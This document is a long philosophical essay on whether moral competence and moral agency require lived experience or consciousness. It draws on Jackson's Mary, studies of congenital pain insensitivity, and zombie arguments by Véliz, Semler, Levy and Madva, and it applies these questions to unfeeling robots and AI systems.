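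To examine the claim about being answerable, the lightning has to strike later. Suppose it struck during the night, after the nurse herself had sat with the patient. In the morning the ward sister asks the copy why the tablets were late. The copy gives a good explanation, which she seems to remember, and wants to apologise to the two patients who waited, although she didn't keep them waiting. Perhaps the nurse also promised the frightened man that she would look in before his operation. The copy feels bound by that promise, but she never made it. She owes neither the apology nor the visit, even though she is internally just like someone who owes both.

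A further question is whether she can be responsible for what she does from now on. Philosophers call beings like her instant agents. Alfred Mele argues that an agent's history can bear on whether she is responsible, while Michael McKenna, in *A Modest Historical Theory of Moral Responsibility* (2016), finds both sides appealing and remains officially neutral. An intermediate view is that an agent needs no past, but that any past she does have must be of the right sort, which would rule out brainwashing. Mele also discusses how children first become responsible for anything. Every child has a first responsible act, so responsibility cannot always require earlier ones. If the copy mocked a frightened patient on her first evening, most of us would resent it on his behalf, and learning about the lightning would not obviously change our minds.

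### Whether standing is part of competence

The copy lacks the nurse's debts because owing something is a standing, meaning a position in relation to other people, rather than an ability. Similarly, a perfect forgery of a ten-pound note is physically just like a real one, but it is still a forgery because the Bank of England did not issue it. If two people can be alike inside and differ in what they owe, no description of their internal processing will capture that difference. Such a description may fully capture the ability to notice fear, since that ability depends on what a person would do on encountering it. A cognitive reinterpretation can therefore succeed for the abilities that people get from social life but fail for the standings.

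A critic might widen the cognitive system to include other people, as Clark and Chalmers widened it to include Otto's notebook. The nurse's standing would then consist of information spread across many people. The ward sister expects an explanation, the patients expect their tablets, and all of them would object if she ignored these expectations. Bicchieri's expectations and conditional preferences could supply most of the details. But calling this a wide cognitive property concedes a good deal, because the critic wanted to show that a being with the right information and processing could have moral competence without living among others, and on the wide account the others are part of the system. The phrase "what her colleagues would hold her to" also refers to the social factor that the reinterpretation was supposed to leave out.

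The view that standing is only a pattern of expectations also has a moral difficulty. Slaveholders did not expect to answer to the people they enslaved, and the law supported them, but enslaved people still had every right to demand their freedom. On this view, they would have lacked that right until enough other people believed in it.

The critic may do better to say that standing is a matter of social recognition and has nothing to do with competence. A surgeon whose licence expires at midnight can operate just as well at five past. Likewise, whether others ask a being for its reasons or blame it would not change its moral competence. This seems right about the copy. Her lack of obligations from the past doesn't reduce her ability to notice, judge, understand or be moved. Even answering for one's conduct, which seemed the most social of the nurse's five abilities, is partly within her power.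 She can give her reasons and make amends as well as anyone, although she isn't the person who owes them for last night.

Recognition still can't account for all of standing, because people can withhold it from those who deserve it, as slaveholders did, and grant it where it is out of place. Someone who feels guilty about neglecting an AI companion does not give the companion a right to complain by feeling that way. Recognition seems to be a response to something, which Darwall identifies as second-personal competence. His view fits the critic's position fairly well, because it makes the basic standing of a moral agent depend on an ability. If that ability can be restated as a cognitive property, a being that had it would deserve the standing whether or not anyone had noticed.

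Vallor and Vierkant would doubt that the ability can last long by itself. If responsible agency is a skill that other people's reactions maintain, then the copy needs those reactions from now on, even though she never needed them before. If nobody ever again asked her why the tablets were late, or minded that they were, she might slowly stop noticing who was waiting, as the nurse would have. A critic could propose regular reports of what went wrong and who suffered, to keep her in practice. But Vallor and Vierkant's clinician became more careful because the patient's pain affected her, and reports would work as well only if they affected the copy in the same way.

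## Knowing what suffering is like

A clinician can learn from a report that her patient is in pain without learning what the pain is like. The nurse who sat with the frightened man had been afraid herself, and many people would say her own fear taught her something she could not have read on a chart. Some philosophers add that without such knowledge she could not have understood why it would have been wrong to leave him alone. Their arguments build on a thought experiment about a woman who has never seen colour.

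### Mary and the burned hand

In 1982 Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From a black-and-white television she has learned every physical fact about colour vision, including what happens in people's eyes and brains when they look at a ripe tomato. When she leaves the room and sees one, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* explains the conclusion that the complete physical truth is not the whole truth, and that physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical, is therefore false.

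Whether physicalism is true matters less for moral competence than whether Mary could have learned what seeing red is like without seeing it. A physicalist can deny that she learns a new kind of fact and still agree that she had to see something red to learn what it is like. Defending physicalism is therefore not enough to show that moral competence does not require lived experience.

Kahane (2009), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, applies Jackson's idea to value. Suppose that Mary was born unable to feel pain, learns every physical fact about it, and invents a cure, which she takes. Then she burns her hand. Kahane argues that someone in her position gains new normative knowledge, meaning knowledge about what is good or bad or what there is reason to do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

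1. Before the burn, Mary can know all the physical facts about pain, as well as what people want and how they reason.
2. When she burns her hand, she learns something about why pain is bad and why there is reason to avoid it.
3. If reasons depended only on what people want, she could have worked this out from what she already knew.
4. So some reasons depend on something else.

Kahane argues against internalism about practical reason, the view that what a person has reason to do depends on her own desires and motives. An internalist might reply that Mary always knew she would want the pain to stop, and that burning her hand gives her this desire and therefore the reason. A defender of Kahane can answer that Mary now also sees why anyone would want the pain to stop. They disagree about whether seeing this is further knowledge or only what a very strong desire feels like.

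In *Pain, dislike and experience* (2009), Kahane considers the related view that pain is bad only because people dislike it. Shepherd and Levy describe one of his arguments against this view in *Consciousness and Morality* (2020). Kahane thinks it makes no sense to suppose that someone could have exactly the same total experience as in excruciating pain, including the felt dislike, but enjoy it. He thinks the best explanation is that suffering is bad because of how it feels, though he admits that this does not strictly follow.

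None of this is yet about moral competence. Mary could learn that her own pain is bad without caring about anyone else's, and she might have been able to learn it in some other way. Defenders of lived experience must answer both points. They include Carissa Véliz, who uses experiential knowledge to argue that algorithms cannot be moral agents.

In *Metaethical Experientialism*, Lee argues that anyone who knows what extreme pain is like is in a position to know that it is bad, and invites doubters to press a hand against a hot skillet for several seconds. But Lee makes this claim only about the value of experiences, and assumes that knowledge of what is obligatory must come from elsewhere. Mary could learn from a burned hand that burns are bad, but not whether a nurse should keep two patients waiting to sit with a third.

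### Why people avoid pain

In *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, Mørch argues that a person who feels pain for the first time also learns why people avoid it. Mørch imagines Maya, who has never felt pain and does not know that people avoid it. After stepping barefoot on a nail, Maya can predict, without watching how anyone behaves, that she and everyone else will try to avoid this feeling unless they have a reason to put up with it, such as cleaning a wound.

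Mørch thinks feeling pain gives people a kind of knowledge that physics doesn't. Scientists discover physical laws by observing many cases, and even when they can explain one law by another, they can still ask why the second law holds. Someone who has felt pain knows that people avoid it because of how it feels, and has no further question about why.

Someone who had never felt pain could still learn the pattern in an afternoon on the ward, and could then predict what patients would do about as well as Maya. She would lack the explanation for it, which may be a real loss, but explaining why people avoid pain is different from explaining why it is wrong to cause it. A torturer, for example, knows why his victim wants him to stop and relies on that knowledge.

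### Indifference as ignorance

In *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, Atiq thinks that even the torturer lacks some knowledge. Atiq draws on Bertrand Russell's idea of knowledge by acquaintance, which is knowing a thing by being directly aware of it rather than by knowing truths about it. People know their own headaches in this way. The torturer may have had similar pains and may know many truths about his victim's pain, but he has never been directly aware of that particular pain.

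Suppose a torturer could be directly aware of both his victim's pain and the victim's aversion to it. Atiq argues that nothing in an experience marks it as belonging to one person rather than another. We can imagine, for example, two people who share part of a brain and feel the same headache, each unaware of the other. If Atiq is right, the torturer would feel the aversion as his own and have some motive to end the pain, though he might have stronger motives to continue. Indifference to suffering is therefore partly a failure of knowledge.

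Atiq also discusses the conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana, whose brains are joined by a band of tissue. They once howled in unison over a headache. But after a fall while sledging, Krista said she felt her sister's pain and that it did not hurt her. She may have felt a weaker version of the pain, or she may have been aware of it without feeling averse to it. Atiq does not think the case settles the matter.

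The nurse has never been acquainted with anyone else's pain either, which is a difficulty for this account. Atiq accepts this, and distinguishes kind people from cruel ones by their empathy. When the nurse feels distress on the patient's behalf, she is acquainted only with her own distress, but this resembles what it would be like to be acquainted with his. She could relieve her distress by hurrying past his bed. Atiq thinks doing so would be an intellectual vice, like believing something because it is comforting, and that staying and helping shows intellectual courage.

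This gives a reason, which the simulated agents with coupled drives lacked, not to escape another person's distress by ignoring it. But it seems to misplace the fault. If the nurse hurried past, her main failing would be letting the patient down, not avoiding an uncomfortable reality. Atiq replies that people can stay for several reasons at once, including care for the other person. That is plausible, but then care supplies much of the reason to stay that knowledge was supposed to supply.

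The account also raises a problem for defenders of lived experience. Atiq defines direct acquaintance with another's pain as something more than knowing truths or having abilities, so it is hard to restate as information. But if moral competence required such acquaintance, no human being would be morally competent.

### Abilities and new concepts

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied to Jackson that Mary gains abilities when she sees the tomato, such as imagining, remembering and recognising red, but learns no new fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* groups this reply with the view that Mary gains only acquaintance, because she learns no new truth on either view. Likewise, after burning her hand, she can imagine and recognise a bodily state that she had only read about.

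This view helps those who doubt that moral competence requires lived experience, because people can often gain the same ability in different ways. Lewis allowed that brain surgery could in principle give someone the ability to imagine an experience she had never had. The copy of the nurse that lightning created would also have this ability. On her first evening, she could imagine being a frightened patient, although she had never been one. If this ability is what matters, past experience contributes to moral competence only as a cause of the ability. Moral competence might still require being able to feel something, because vividly imagining a pain is often unpleasant in itself.

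The ability to imagine pain is useful. Suppose a nurse has to change the dressing on a burn just after the patient has had morphine. If she can imagine the pain, she may think of waiting for the drug to work. A colleague who can't imagine it may wait only when instructed to. But imagining pain does not obviously amount to understanding why it matters. Mørch similarly objects that new abilities would not explain why people avoid pain unless some fact about pain explained it.

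Other physicalists, including Brian Loar and David Papineau, say that Mary does gain knowledge, but only by coming to think in a new way about a fact she already knew. A new way of thinking about a fact can make a large difference to what someone does. In an example from John Perry, a shopper follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the person with the torn bag, until he realises that the bag is in his own trolley. He already knew that someone was making a mess, but he rearranges his bag only when he thinks, "I am making a mess." Similarly, Mary may know for years that burns put people in a certain state, but begin to wince for them only when she can think of that state as "this".

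This reply protects physicalism, but it concedes more to the defender of lived experience than Lewis's does. Perhaps only someone who has felt pain, or at least could feel it, can think of it in the new way. Lee suggests that a purely functional concept of pain, which picks it out by its causes and effects, would arguably not enable anyone to know that pain is bad. That seems too strong, because "the state that people beg others to end" is a functional description, and someone who knew only that much about pain would have excellent evidence that it was bad for the people in it. More plausibly, she would know that pain is bad without fully seeing why.

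### Pain as a report or a command

A more ambitious reply is that pain itself consists of information. Representationalists hold that a pain in the wrist represents damage in the wrist, and the strong version of their view is that how a pain feels is nothing more than what it represents. *Towards Affective-Evaluativism* describes evaluativism as an update to this view that tries to explain why pain is unpleasant. Evaluativists hold that pain represents the damage as bad. On another view, pain is more like a command to make something stop. If one of these theories is right, a very different being might have everything that matters about pain, as long as it could carry the same information or command.

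Kinakin (2024), in *Essays in the Philosophy of Motivation, Normativity, and Self-knowledge*, argues that strong representationalism makes it hard to explain why people take painkillers. People take them because their pain is bad for them and they want it to end. If pain were only a report of damage, taking a painkiller would be like switching off a fire alarm while the building burned. But a patient with a broken wrist is not confused when he asks for morphine, and it does him good even though his wrist is still broken. Kinakin concludes that we should give up strong representationalism if we want to explain what makes pain motivating and bad.

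Evaluativism may have the same trouble. Mitchell's *Can Evaluativism about Unpleasant Pains meet the Normative Condition?* gives the example of a torturer who drills into someone's tooth. The damage to the tooth and the fear are bad for the victim, but the pain seems bad too. Representing the damage as bad does not obviously explain why the pain is bad, because a dentist's notes can represent damage as bad without causing any pain.

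Lee imagines a demon who has fed you hallucinations all your life. You would have to accept that the red tomatoes you saw never existed, but you would not conclude that nothing bad had happened when you were in pain. A real example is the pain some people feel in an amputated foot. There is no damage in the foot for the pain to signal, and a command to protect the foot would be pointless, but these patients still need help.

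O'Sullivan and Schroer (2012), in *Painful Reasons*, argue that representationalism is better than its rivals at explaining why pain hurts. They object that functionalism explains why pain hurts in terms of its usual effects, when pain has those effects because it hurts. A critic who gives up representationalism for functionalism would need to answer this objection.

However, the critic can defend a cognitive account of moral competence without winning this argument. Theories of pain concern what happens in the patient with the broken wrist. Even if he has to feel something for there to be anything bad to relieve, it doesn't follow that the nurse must feel pain, or have ever felt it, to know that he needs morphine. Anyone who claims that her experience matters needs a further argument about what she would fail to know or understand without it.

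### Judging what one has never felt

Most people who condemn torture have never been tortured, and people can be considerate towards a widow without having lost a husband. If people had to experience a kind of suffering to be morally competent about it, hardly anyone would be competent about the worst kinds. Defenders of lived experience can avoid this conclusion by distinguishing acquiring a concept from applying it. People might need some experience to acquire the concept of suffering, but then be able to apply it to cases quite unlike their own.

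David Hume similarly thought that someone who had seen every shade of blue except one could imagine the missing shade from those on either side of it. A person who has had a toothache and been frightened could perhaps work out in the same way that torture is much worse. It is less clear how far this kind of reasoning extends. Marco Loggia, a pain researcher quoted in Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*, asks how a man can understand menstrual pain, and how anyone can empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail.

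The claim that moral competence requires having suffered is easier to believe if the experience need not closely resemble the other person's, but then it explains less. If any unpleasant experience is enough, nearly everyone qualifies, including most people who behave cruelly. If the experience has to be similar, it will often be less useful than good information. Someone who was mostly relieved when a difficult father died may understand a grieving colleague less well than a friend who has lost nobody but has listened to many people who have. Experience can even mislead, as when a nurse who found her own operation easy underestimates how frightened a patient is.

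Applying the concept well also takes more than feeling the right thing. Shepherd and Levy discuss an example from Preston Werner in which two people see youths pouring petrol on a cat. Norma is horrified, while Pathos, whose empathy is impaired, has no strong reaction. Werner argues that only Norma's experience presents the act as bad. But a shooting in an alley may look the same whether it is murder or self-defence, so a witness may be equally horrified either way and will have to find out what happened before judging it.

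### What hearsay leaves out

If Mary had asked other people before she burned her hand, they would have told her that pain is bad. In a 2009 article, the philosopher Alison Hills used an example to explain what this sort of testimony leaves out. Eleanor has always enjoyed meat, and then learns that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and she believes him. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but argues that Eleanor does not understand why.

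Hills treats moral understanding as a set of abilities. A person who understands why an act is wrong can follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reasons herself, and do the same in similar cases that nobody has discussed with her. Eleanor doesn't gain these abilities just by getting the right answer from her friend. If she then wonders about leather shoes, she will have to ask him again.

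This list doesn't mention feeling. Suppose a nurse who has never felt pain learns that she should wait for the morphine before changing a dressing. At first she is in Eleanor's position. Later she realises without being told that she should also wait before moving a patient with a broken hip, and explains that the pain would be severe and a few minutes' delay would do no harm. She now seems to meet Hills's conditions, at least for cases like these. Feeling pain herself could have given her these abilities sooner, but so could explanations and practice.

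A defender of lived experience may say that the nurse does not grasp her own explanation. A woman blind from birth could learn which curtains clash with which carpets, and explain her choices by repeating what people say about colours, but we might doubt that she understood the point of them. Similarly, the nurse may only have learned to say "because it would hurt". Hills's conditions can help us check whether she understands it, because someone who was only repeating what others had told her should do worse in cases they had not covered.

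### People who have never felt pain

Some people are born with nerves that do not carry pain signals normally, so they can burn themselves or break a bone without noticing. A few have later had something like Mary's experience. *Case Report* describes a woman of 37 with this condition who developed symptoms after childbirth that she readily described as pain, though she had never felt the ordinary kind. *Endogenous opioids contribute to insensitivity to pain in humans and mice* describes another patient, who was given naloxone, a drug that blocks the body's own opioids. The patient had noticed no brief pulses of laser heat before taking the drug, but detected 80 per cent of them while on it, nearly as many as healthy people did. Both studies were about nerves, so they do not show whether either patient learned anything about why pain is bad.

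Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested whether people with this condition can recognise pain in others by comparing 12 patients with people who could feel pain. *Misery and Empathy* (2006), a blog post about the study, reports that the patients had been unable to feel normal pain anywhere in their bodies since birth, and showed no discomfort when pricked, pinched or exposed to temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius. The patients then judged other people's pain in three ways.

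| What they judged | Examples | Patients compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| Written descriptions | Having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, a mosquito bite | No difference |
| Facial expressions | Faces of people in pain | Very similar |
| Video clips with no visible or audible reaction | A gymnast falling from a bar, a boxer badly straining an ankle | Lower and more varied ratings, with less distress |

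The patients scored about as high as the others on a questionnaire about emotional empathy. Patients with more empathy gave higher ratings of the pain they saw in faces and accidents, but there was no such relationship among people who could feel pain. Danziger and his colleagues concluded that people do not need to experience pain normally to perceive it in others or empathise with them, but may greatly underestimate it if they lack both emotional cues and enough empathy.

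In a later study, Danziger's team scanned the brains of people watching others in pain. According to *Walking a fine line*, the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex responded both in the patients and in people who could feel pain. The British Psychological Society reports that empathy scores correlated with activity in areas that help people take another's perspective, but only in the patients. Danziger and his colleagues suggested that the patients used perspective-taking to compensate for being unable to simulate the pain.

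These results count against the claim that someone must have felt bodily pain to recognise it in others or be moved by it. They do not rule out the weaker claim that someone must have had some kind of unpleasant experience. People with this condition can still be frightened, lonely or heartbroken. One woman with the condition felt pain only once in her life, when she had a headache soon after her brother's sudden death. The patients in Danziger's study might have understood a gymnast's fall by drawing on other bad experiences, much as people who can feel pain do when they think about torture.

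The video clips are the best evidence that missing an experience makes it harder to recognize in others. The patients had heard people talk about dentists all their lives, and they could read a grimace. A silent fall from a gymnastics bar may have given them far fewer clues. One would expect this kind of failure from people who had learned about pain partly through hearsay. But a critic can say that they lacked information, such as how much a badly strained ankle hurts compared with a bruised back, and that someone could teach them. The researchers did not test whether teaching would help, and the link with empathy is also uncertain because there were only 12 patients.

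The study comes closest to measuring whether the patients notice other people's pain. It did not test whether they thought it would be wrong to hurt anyone, or whether they would have helped. A carer who had never felt pain might do well with most patients on a ward, because they wince, complain and ask for tablets. She would be more likely to fail a patient who kept a straight face and said he was fine, unless she had learned to ask him again.

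## Moral agency without feeling or consciousness

A carer who cannot feel pain can still be frightened or lonely, so she has some bad experiences to draw on. Philosophers have imagined a more extreme case, a being called a zombie that looks, talks and acts as we do but has never felt anything. The nurse's zombie double would notice the patient's grip on the bed rail, sit with him for twenty minutes, and apologise the next morning to the patients who had waited. She would say that she had been worried about him, but she would have had no experience of worry or of anything else.

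Philosophers of mind use zombies to argue about whether consciousness is physical. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, uses them to argue that a being without feelings could not be a moral agent, one that acts for moral reasons and is responsible for what it does.

### Why a zombie might value nothing

Véliz accepts that we can imagine zombies giving to charity or insulting people. But a hurricane also does harm, and nobody thinks it is an agent. Her argument that zombies are not moral agents either runs roughly as follows:

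1. To act for a moral reason, a being has to value something.
2. Only a being that can feel, at least pleasure and pain, can value anything.
3. So a being that feels nothing cannot act for moral reasons.
4. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
5. So a zombie is not a moral agent.

Suppose a robot offers to carry a woman's shopping whenever it sees her struggling. According to Véliz, the robot is following an instruction, and the woman's aching arms are not its reason for helping, because it has no idea what aching arms feel like and no wish to relieve them. Similarly, if a zombie is standing on someone's foot and gets off when she says it hurts, Véliz doubts that her pain was its reason for moving. People imagine how their actions would affect others, and flinch or smile at the thought, which moves them to act. For a being that felt nothing, "values" would be items on a list,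 perhaps each with a number for how much it counts.

She takes the second premise from David Hume, who held that belief never moves anyone to act without some passion. A critic can agree that action needs more than belief, but say that the other ingredient is a desire, which need not feel like anything. Hume himself described "calm" passions, which people know more by their effects than by how they feel.

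Much of the rest of the paper is about the algorithms of its time. An algorithm that targets poor people with adverts for worthless colleges cannot consider whether this is right, and nobody can persuade it to stop. A program instructed never to make people cry would not vaccinate children. A zombie would not share these failures of performance. It would vaccinate the child, and might resign from the college after a conversation with a friend, so only the claim about valuing counts against it.

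Véliz also warns that if we treat algorithms as responsible, the people who build and use them will escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful, but it does not settle whether algorithms or zombies are moral agents. Holding an algorithm responsible also need not excuse those people, just as we can blame a nurse for what she did and still blame the hospital for training her badly.

Kenneth Himma reaches a similar conclusion from a more traditional list of requirements. A moral agent must choose its acts freely, unlike a man whom someone has injected with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry. It must also know right from wrong, which means having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in plain cases. Himma thinks each of these requirements presupposes consciousness, though none explicitly includes it. He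 also thinks it is irrational to praise or punish a being that cannot feel anything like pride or shame.

The zombie nurse would do well on every item in this list that anyone could check. The point about pride and shame is harder to answer, because locking up a being that minds nothing is hardly a punishment. But when we blame people, we also tell them what they did wrong and ask them to put it right, and the zombie could respond to that. We also don't excuse a swindler because he can no longer feel ashamed.

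### Building a moral agent without consciousness

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, asks us to imagine helping engineers build a robot that is a moral agent without making it phenomenally conscious. She assumes that the robot needs access consciousness. She then argues that it could have each of four capacities that a moral agent needs.

The first is action. On the standard theory, a being acts when its beliefs, desires and intentions cause what it does in the right way. A woman who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing this doesn't feel like anything. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without any feeling of wanting. Some theories define desire by pleasure, but Semler objects that if pleasure results from satisfying a desire, it cannot be the desire itself.

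This argument is convincing about beliefs but less so about desires. The teacher wants the marker because she wants to teach, and she may want to teach because of something she cares about and has feelings about. Semler replies that even an ultimate desire need not feel like anything while one has it. Semler's examples show that a particular desire can be unfelt, but not that a being with no feelings at all could have desires.

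A moral agent also needs moral concepts. Toddlers can act, but they are not moral agents because they do not yet have the concept of wrongness. For Semler, having a concept means being able to use it accurately and flexibly. For example, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary can also think that cats are cute. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno objects that "wrong" is like "red". A blind woman with a device that reads light frequencies could sort things by colour, but she would not grasp why some colours seem calm or cheerful, because that depends on how they look. Similarly, someone who had never felt guilt or indignation would miss part of what "wrong" means.

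Semler answers that the blind woman can learn that blue calms people, and even why it does. She lacks part of the concept, but nobody has a complete concept of anything. When we think about someone else's pain, we do not feel it, so we already use a concept of pain from the outside. A robot with only this concept could know that people in pain want it to stop and that causing pain is bad. That seems enough to use the word "wrong" correctly. Semler treats separately the question of whether the robot would understand why pain is bad.

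Her third capacity is responsiveness to moral reasons, which has three parts. Suppose a man can take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would injure nobody. He has to notice that the bystander's injury is morally relevant, treat it as a reason against the short route, and take the longer one because of it. He should also be ready to take the short route if the bystander leaves. Véliz would add that he must feel the pull of the reason. Semler replies that if we learned that someone had made many flexible and sensible moral decisions without being influenced by feeling, we would not conclude that she was unresponsive to reasons. Feelings can also make it hard to do what is right, as when people are afraid or self-interested.

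Semler describes moral understanding using Hills's list of abilities, none of which refers to feeling. She adds that someone who has never been betrayed can understand disloyalty well enough to avoid it, though being betrayed might deepen that understanding. People also understand that it is wrong to hurt an octopus without being able to imagine what an octopus feels.

But everyone in these examples has felt something, and Véliz requires only some experience of pleasure and pain. Semler concedes that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. She thinks her opponents need to explain why a little experience should make so much difference, when people have to go far beyond their own experience to understand a refugee or an octopus.

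Semler's opponents can plausibly answer that a being gets the concept of suffering from a little experience and learns the rest from information. A being might be able to get the concept in some other way, but she has not shown how.

### Motivation and "true" agency

A robot with all four capacities might still lack any motivation to act. Semler grants that people often help because helping feels good or because they would feel guilty otherwise. But most philosophers deny that people act only for their own pleasure. Someone who helps a stranger for the stranger's sake is not motivated by how she expects to feel. The robot could likewise desire other people's well-being. It might even have fewer selfish desires than we do, since it would enjoy nothing.

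The nurse did not sit with the patient in order to feel better, but she may still have been moved by compassion, which is a feeling about him. Even if people do not always pursue their own pleasure, it does not follow that they could be moved without feeling anything. Semler is right that the robot would need some other source of motivation, but Véliz disputes whether a desire without any feeling behind it would be a desire for the patient's good.

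Someone might also object that this is a diluted kind of moral agency. Semler replies that the robot fits the usual definition, because it can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. An objector who counts only conscious intentional actions has to explain why, and must avoid ruling out the many things people do well without conscious thought. Semler accepts that her argument will not persuade those who include emotions in their theory of responsibility.

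We could accept the robot as a moral agent and still keep some jobs for people. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, argues that some decisions call for more than moral agency. An unfeeling agent would have no welfare of its own and no felt emotions, which could be a reason to prefer a person when a relationship matters or someone has to take certain kinds of responsibility. Audrey's family could reasonably prefer the volunteer to a robot of equal moral skill.

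### Whether responsibility needs feeling

Neil Levy defends a similar view about responsibility in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014). People who bump into someone often say, "I didn't see you there." The excuse is that they lacked information, and what they felt at the time hardly matters. According to King and Carruthers's *Responsibility and Consciousness* (2022), Levy thinks responsibility requires access consciousness, which means that information is available throughout the mind, so that a person can check what she is about to do against her other beliefs and values. King and Carruthers also think felt experience is probably irrelevant, but they do not think people need to be aware of what they are doing wrong to be responsible for it. For example, we blame people for forgetting a friend's birthday, and they feel guilty about it, even though forgetting is a lack of awareness.

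Levy uses zombies to show that feeling is unnecessary. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, sets out the argument in this way:

1. A zombie feels nothing.
2. It can nevertheless do anything that a person can.
3. People can do whatever it takes to be morally responsible, which may include deliberating and controlling themselves.
4. So a zombie can also do whatever it takes.
5. So a being can be responsible without phenomenal consciousness.

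Madva objects that the second premise begs the question. If forgiving or resenting someone is partly a matter of feeling something, as Strawson's followers say about the reactive attitudes, then a zombie cannot forgive or resent anyone and can only say the words. Madva also finds it absurd to praise a being wholeheartedly while knowing for certain that it cannot enjoy the praise.

Madva's best example is Zed, an ordinary man who has short spells in which he has no conscious experience but behaves as usual. During one of them, with tears in his eyes, he tells an old friend how deeply sorry he is. She later finds out that he felt nothing. She might well feel cheated and want to have the conversation again, and Madva doubts that Zed apologised at all.

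Zed's friend has missed out on something, since people want an apology to come from remorse. But suppose Zed had promised during the spell to repay her some money, or had cruelly mocked her. She could still expect the money, and she would probably not accept "I felt nothing at the time" as an excuse for the mockery. These reactions suggest that feeling matters more to the worth of an apology than to whether someone can be blamed. A follower of Strawson can reply that we hold Zed responsible during his spells because he normally has feelings.

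In another of Madva's cases, Vera behaves normally but feels a pleasant glow when people blame her and a sting when they praise her. Madva would resent her less for acting badly and admire her more for acting well. That reaction is natural, but we may be assuming that doing right is harder for her. If she functions exactly as we do, that difficulty cannot show in her behaviour. Madva also cites a survey in which most people thought that humanlike machines would be responsible for acting badly if they had sensations, but not if they had none. This is good evidence about how people use the word "responsible", but they could be mistaken about what responsibility requires.

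Madva admits that the reply to Levy rests on intuitions too. Levy thinks feeling cannot matter because it makes no difference to what anyone can do, but someone who is sure that feeling matters will conclude that it does affect what people can do.

### Justice and a good of one's own

The political philosopher John Rawls held that two abilities make someone a full and equal member of society in questions of justice. One is a sense of justice, and the other is a conception of the good, meaning a revisable view of what is worth pursuing in life. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI system without feelings could have both, though they do not think any present system does.

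A sense of justice seems to be the harder of the two, because Rawls required people to act from principles of justice and not merely in line with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that he wanted to exclude people who follow fair rules only while the rules suit them. Such people differ from just people in what they would do if cheating became profitable. A machine could be reliably disposed not to cheat, and one could test this by putting it first in a majority that could exploit others and then in a minority. Kant observed that people cannot be sure even of their own motives, so it would be unfair to demand proof of the machine's.

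A machine without feelings might still have a conception of the good. It might aim to learn as much as it can or to help a community, much as an artist can care about her work above everything and be indifferent to her own happiness. One might object that nothing could be good for the machine, because it would feel nothing when it succeeded. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that philosophers worry about calling something good for a person who is unmoved by it because people should have the final say on what is good for them. By that reasoning, it would be paternalistic to tell a machine that its goals cannot be good for it just because it has no feelings.

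This reply assumes too much. We defer to people about their own good because we already believe that their lives can go well or badly for them. If nothing could go well or badly for the machine, overruling its account of its good would be no more paternalistic than ignoring the goals in a company's mission statement. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's comparison with wine is better. Some people insist that understanding without consciousness is not the real thing, much as only sparkling wine from Champagne may be called champagne. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think this "champagne understanding" would add nothing important for beings that already cooperate fairly and justify themselves to one another.

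That may be right for fair cooperation, which was Rawls's concern. His theory has reason not to require feelings, since it tries to avoid relying on disputed claims about the mind. But an account of fair cooperation need not cover everything moral understanding involves. A nurse could give every patient a fair share of her time and still fail to see why a frightened man needed her.

### Valuing by role and valuing by feeling

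The disagreement between Véliz and her critics is largely about what "value" means, and choosing a definition settles it before the argument starts. If valuing a patient's comfort means noticing threats to it, giving it weight in decisions, making sacrifices for it and trying to repair any harm, then the zombie nurse values it, because she does all of this. If valuing is defined by how it feels, so that it requires warmth, worry or distress, then she does not, because she feels nothing.

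Ordinary cases give some independent support for the view that valuing seems to depend more on its role in a person's thought and action than on what the person feels at the time. If a father with severe depression has felt nothing for his baby in months, but gets up every night to feed her and gives up work he needs so that he can look after her, most of us would say that he values her. If a man weeps at charity appeals but never gives anything and forgets about them within a minute, we would doubt that he values the people in them very much.

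Véliz could accept both judgements. The father once loved the baby in the ordinary way and may do so again, and perhaps he can value her now only because he is capable of such feelings. No human case can rule this out, because everyone who values anything has had feelings. The same difficulty arises with the hypothetical carers who had the information but could not feel fear, since there are no such carers to examine.

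Moral competence requires acting on the considerations that make an action right. It was right for the zombie nurse to stay because the patient was afraid, and she stayed because of his fear, at least in the sense that she would have left if he had been calm. Nothing about her own feelings made staying right. So if she lacks competence, it must be because she cannot grasp why his fear matters. Véliz also says this, arguing that nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without knowing what pain is like. Her claim about valuing therefore gives a critic little reason to change his definition unless it is supported by the argument about Mary and what experience teaches.

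Responsibility is different, because Himma and Madva think it depends partly on what a being feels when others praise or blame it. One could therefore hold that the zombie nurse is morally competent without being a moral agent in the full sense.

### What a perfect duplicate can and cannot show

A zombie is the most extreme case of the substitution test, because it lacks all feeling. By definition, a nurse's zombie double passes every test that she passes, so comparing them cannot show whether feeling affects our behaviour. The nurse's fear for the patient may be what keeps her at the bedside, even if something unfelt keeps her double there.

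The thought experiment also doesn't show that anyone could build such a being. Semler answers Rodogno partly by saying that a zombie would use the word "wrong" just as people do. This is true only because philosophers have described zombies that way. Whether an unfeeling robot could learn to use the word the same way is an engineering question. Madva raises the possibility that anything that functions as people do must be conscious. In that case, every being with our moral abilities would be conscious, but consciousness might still not be what gives it those abilities.

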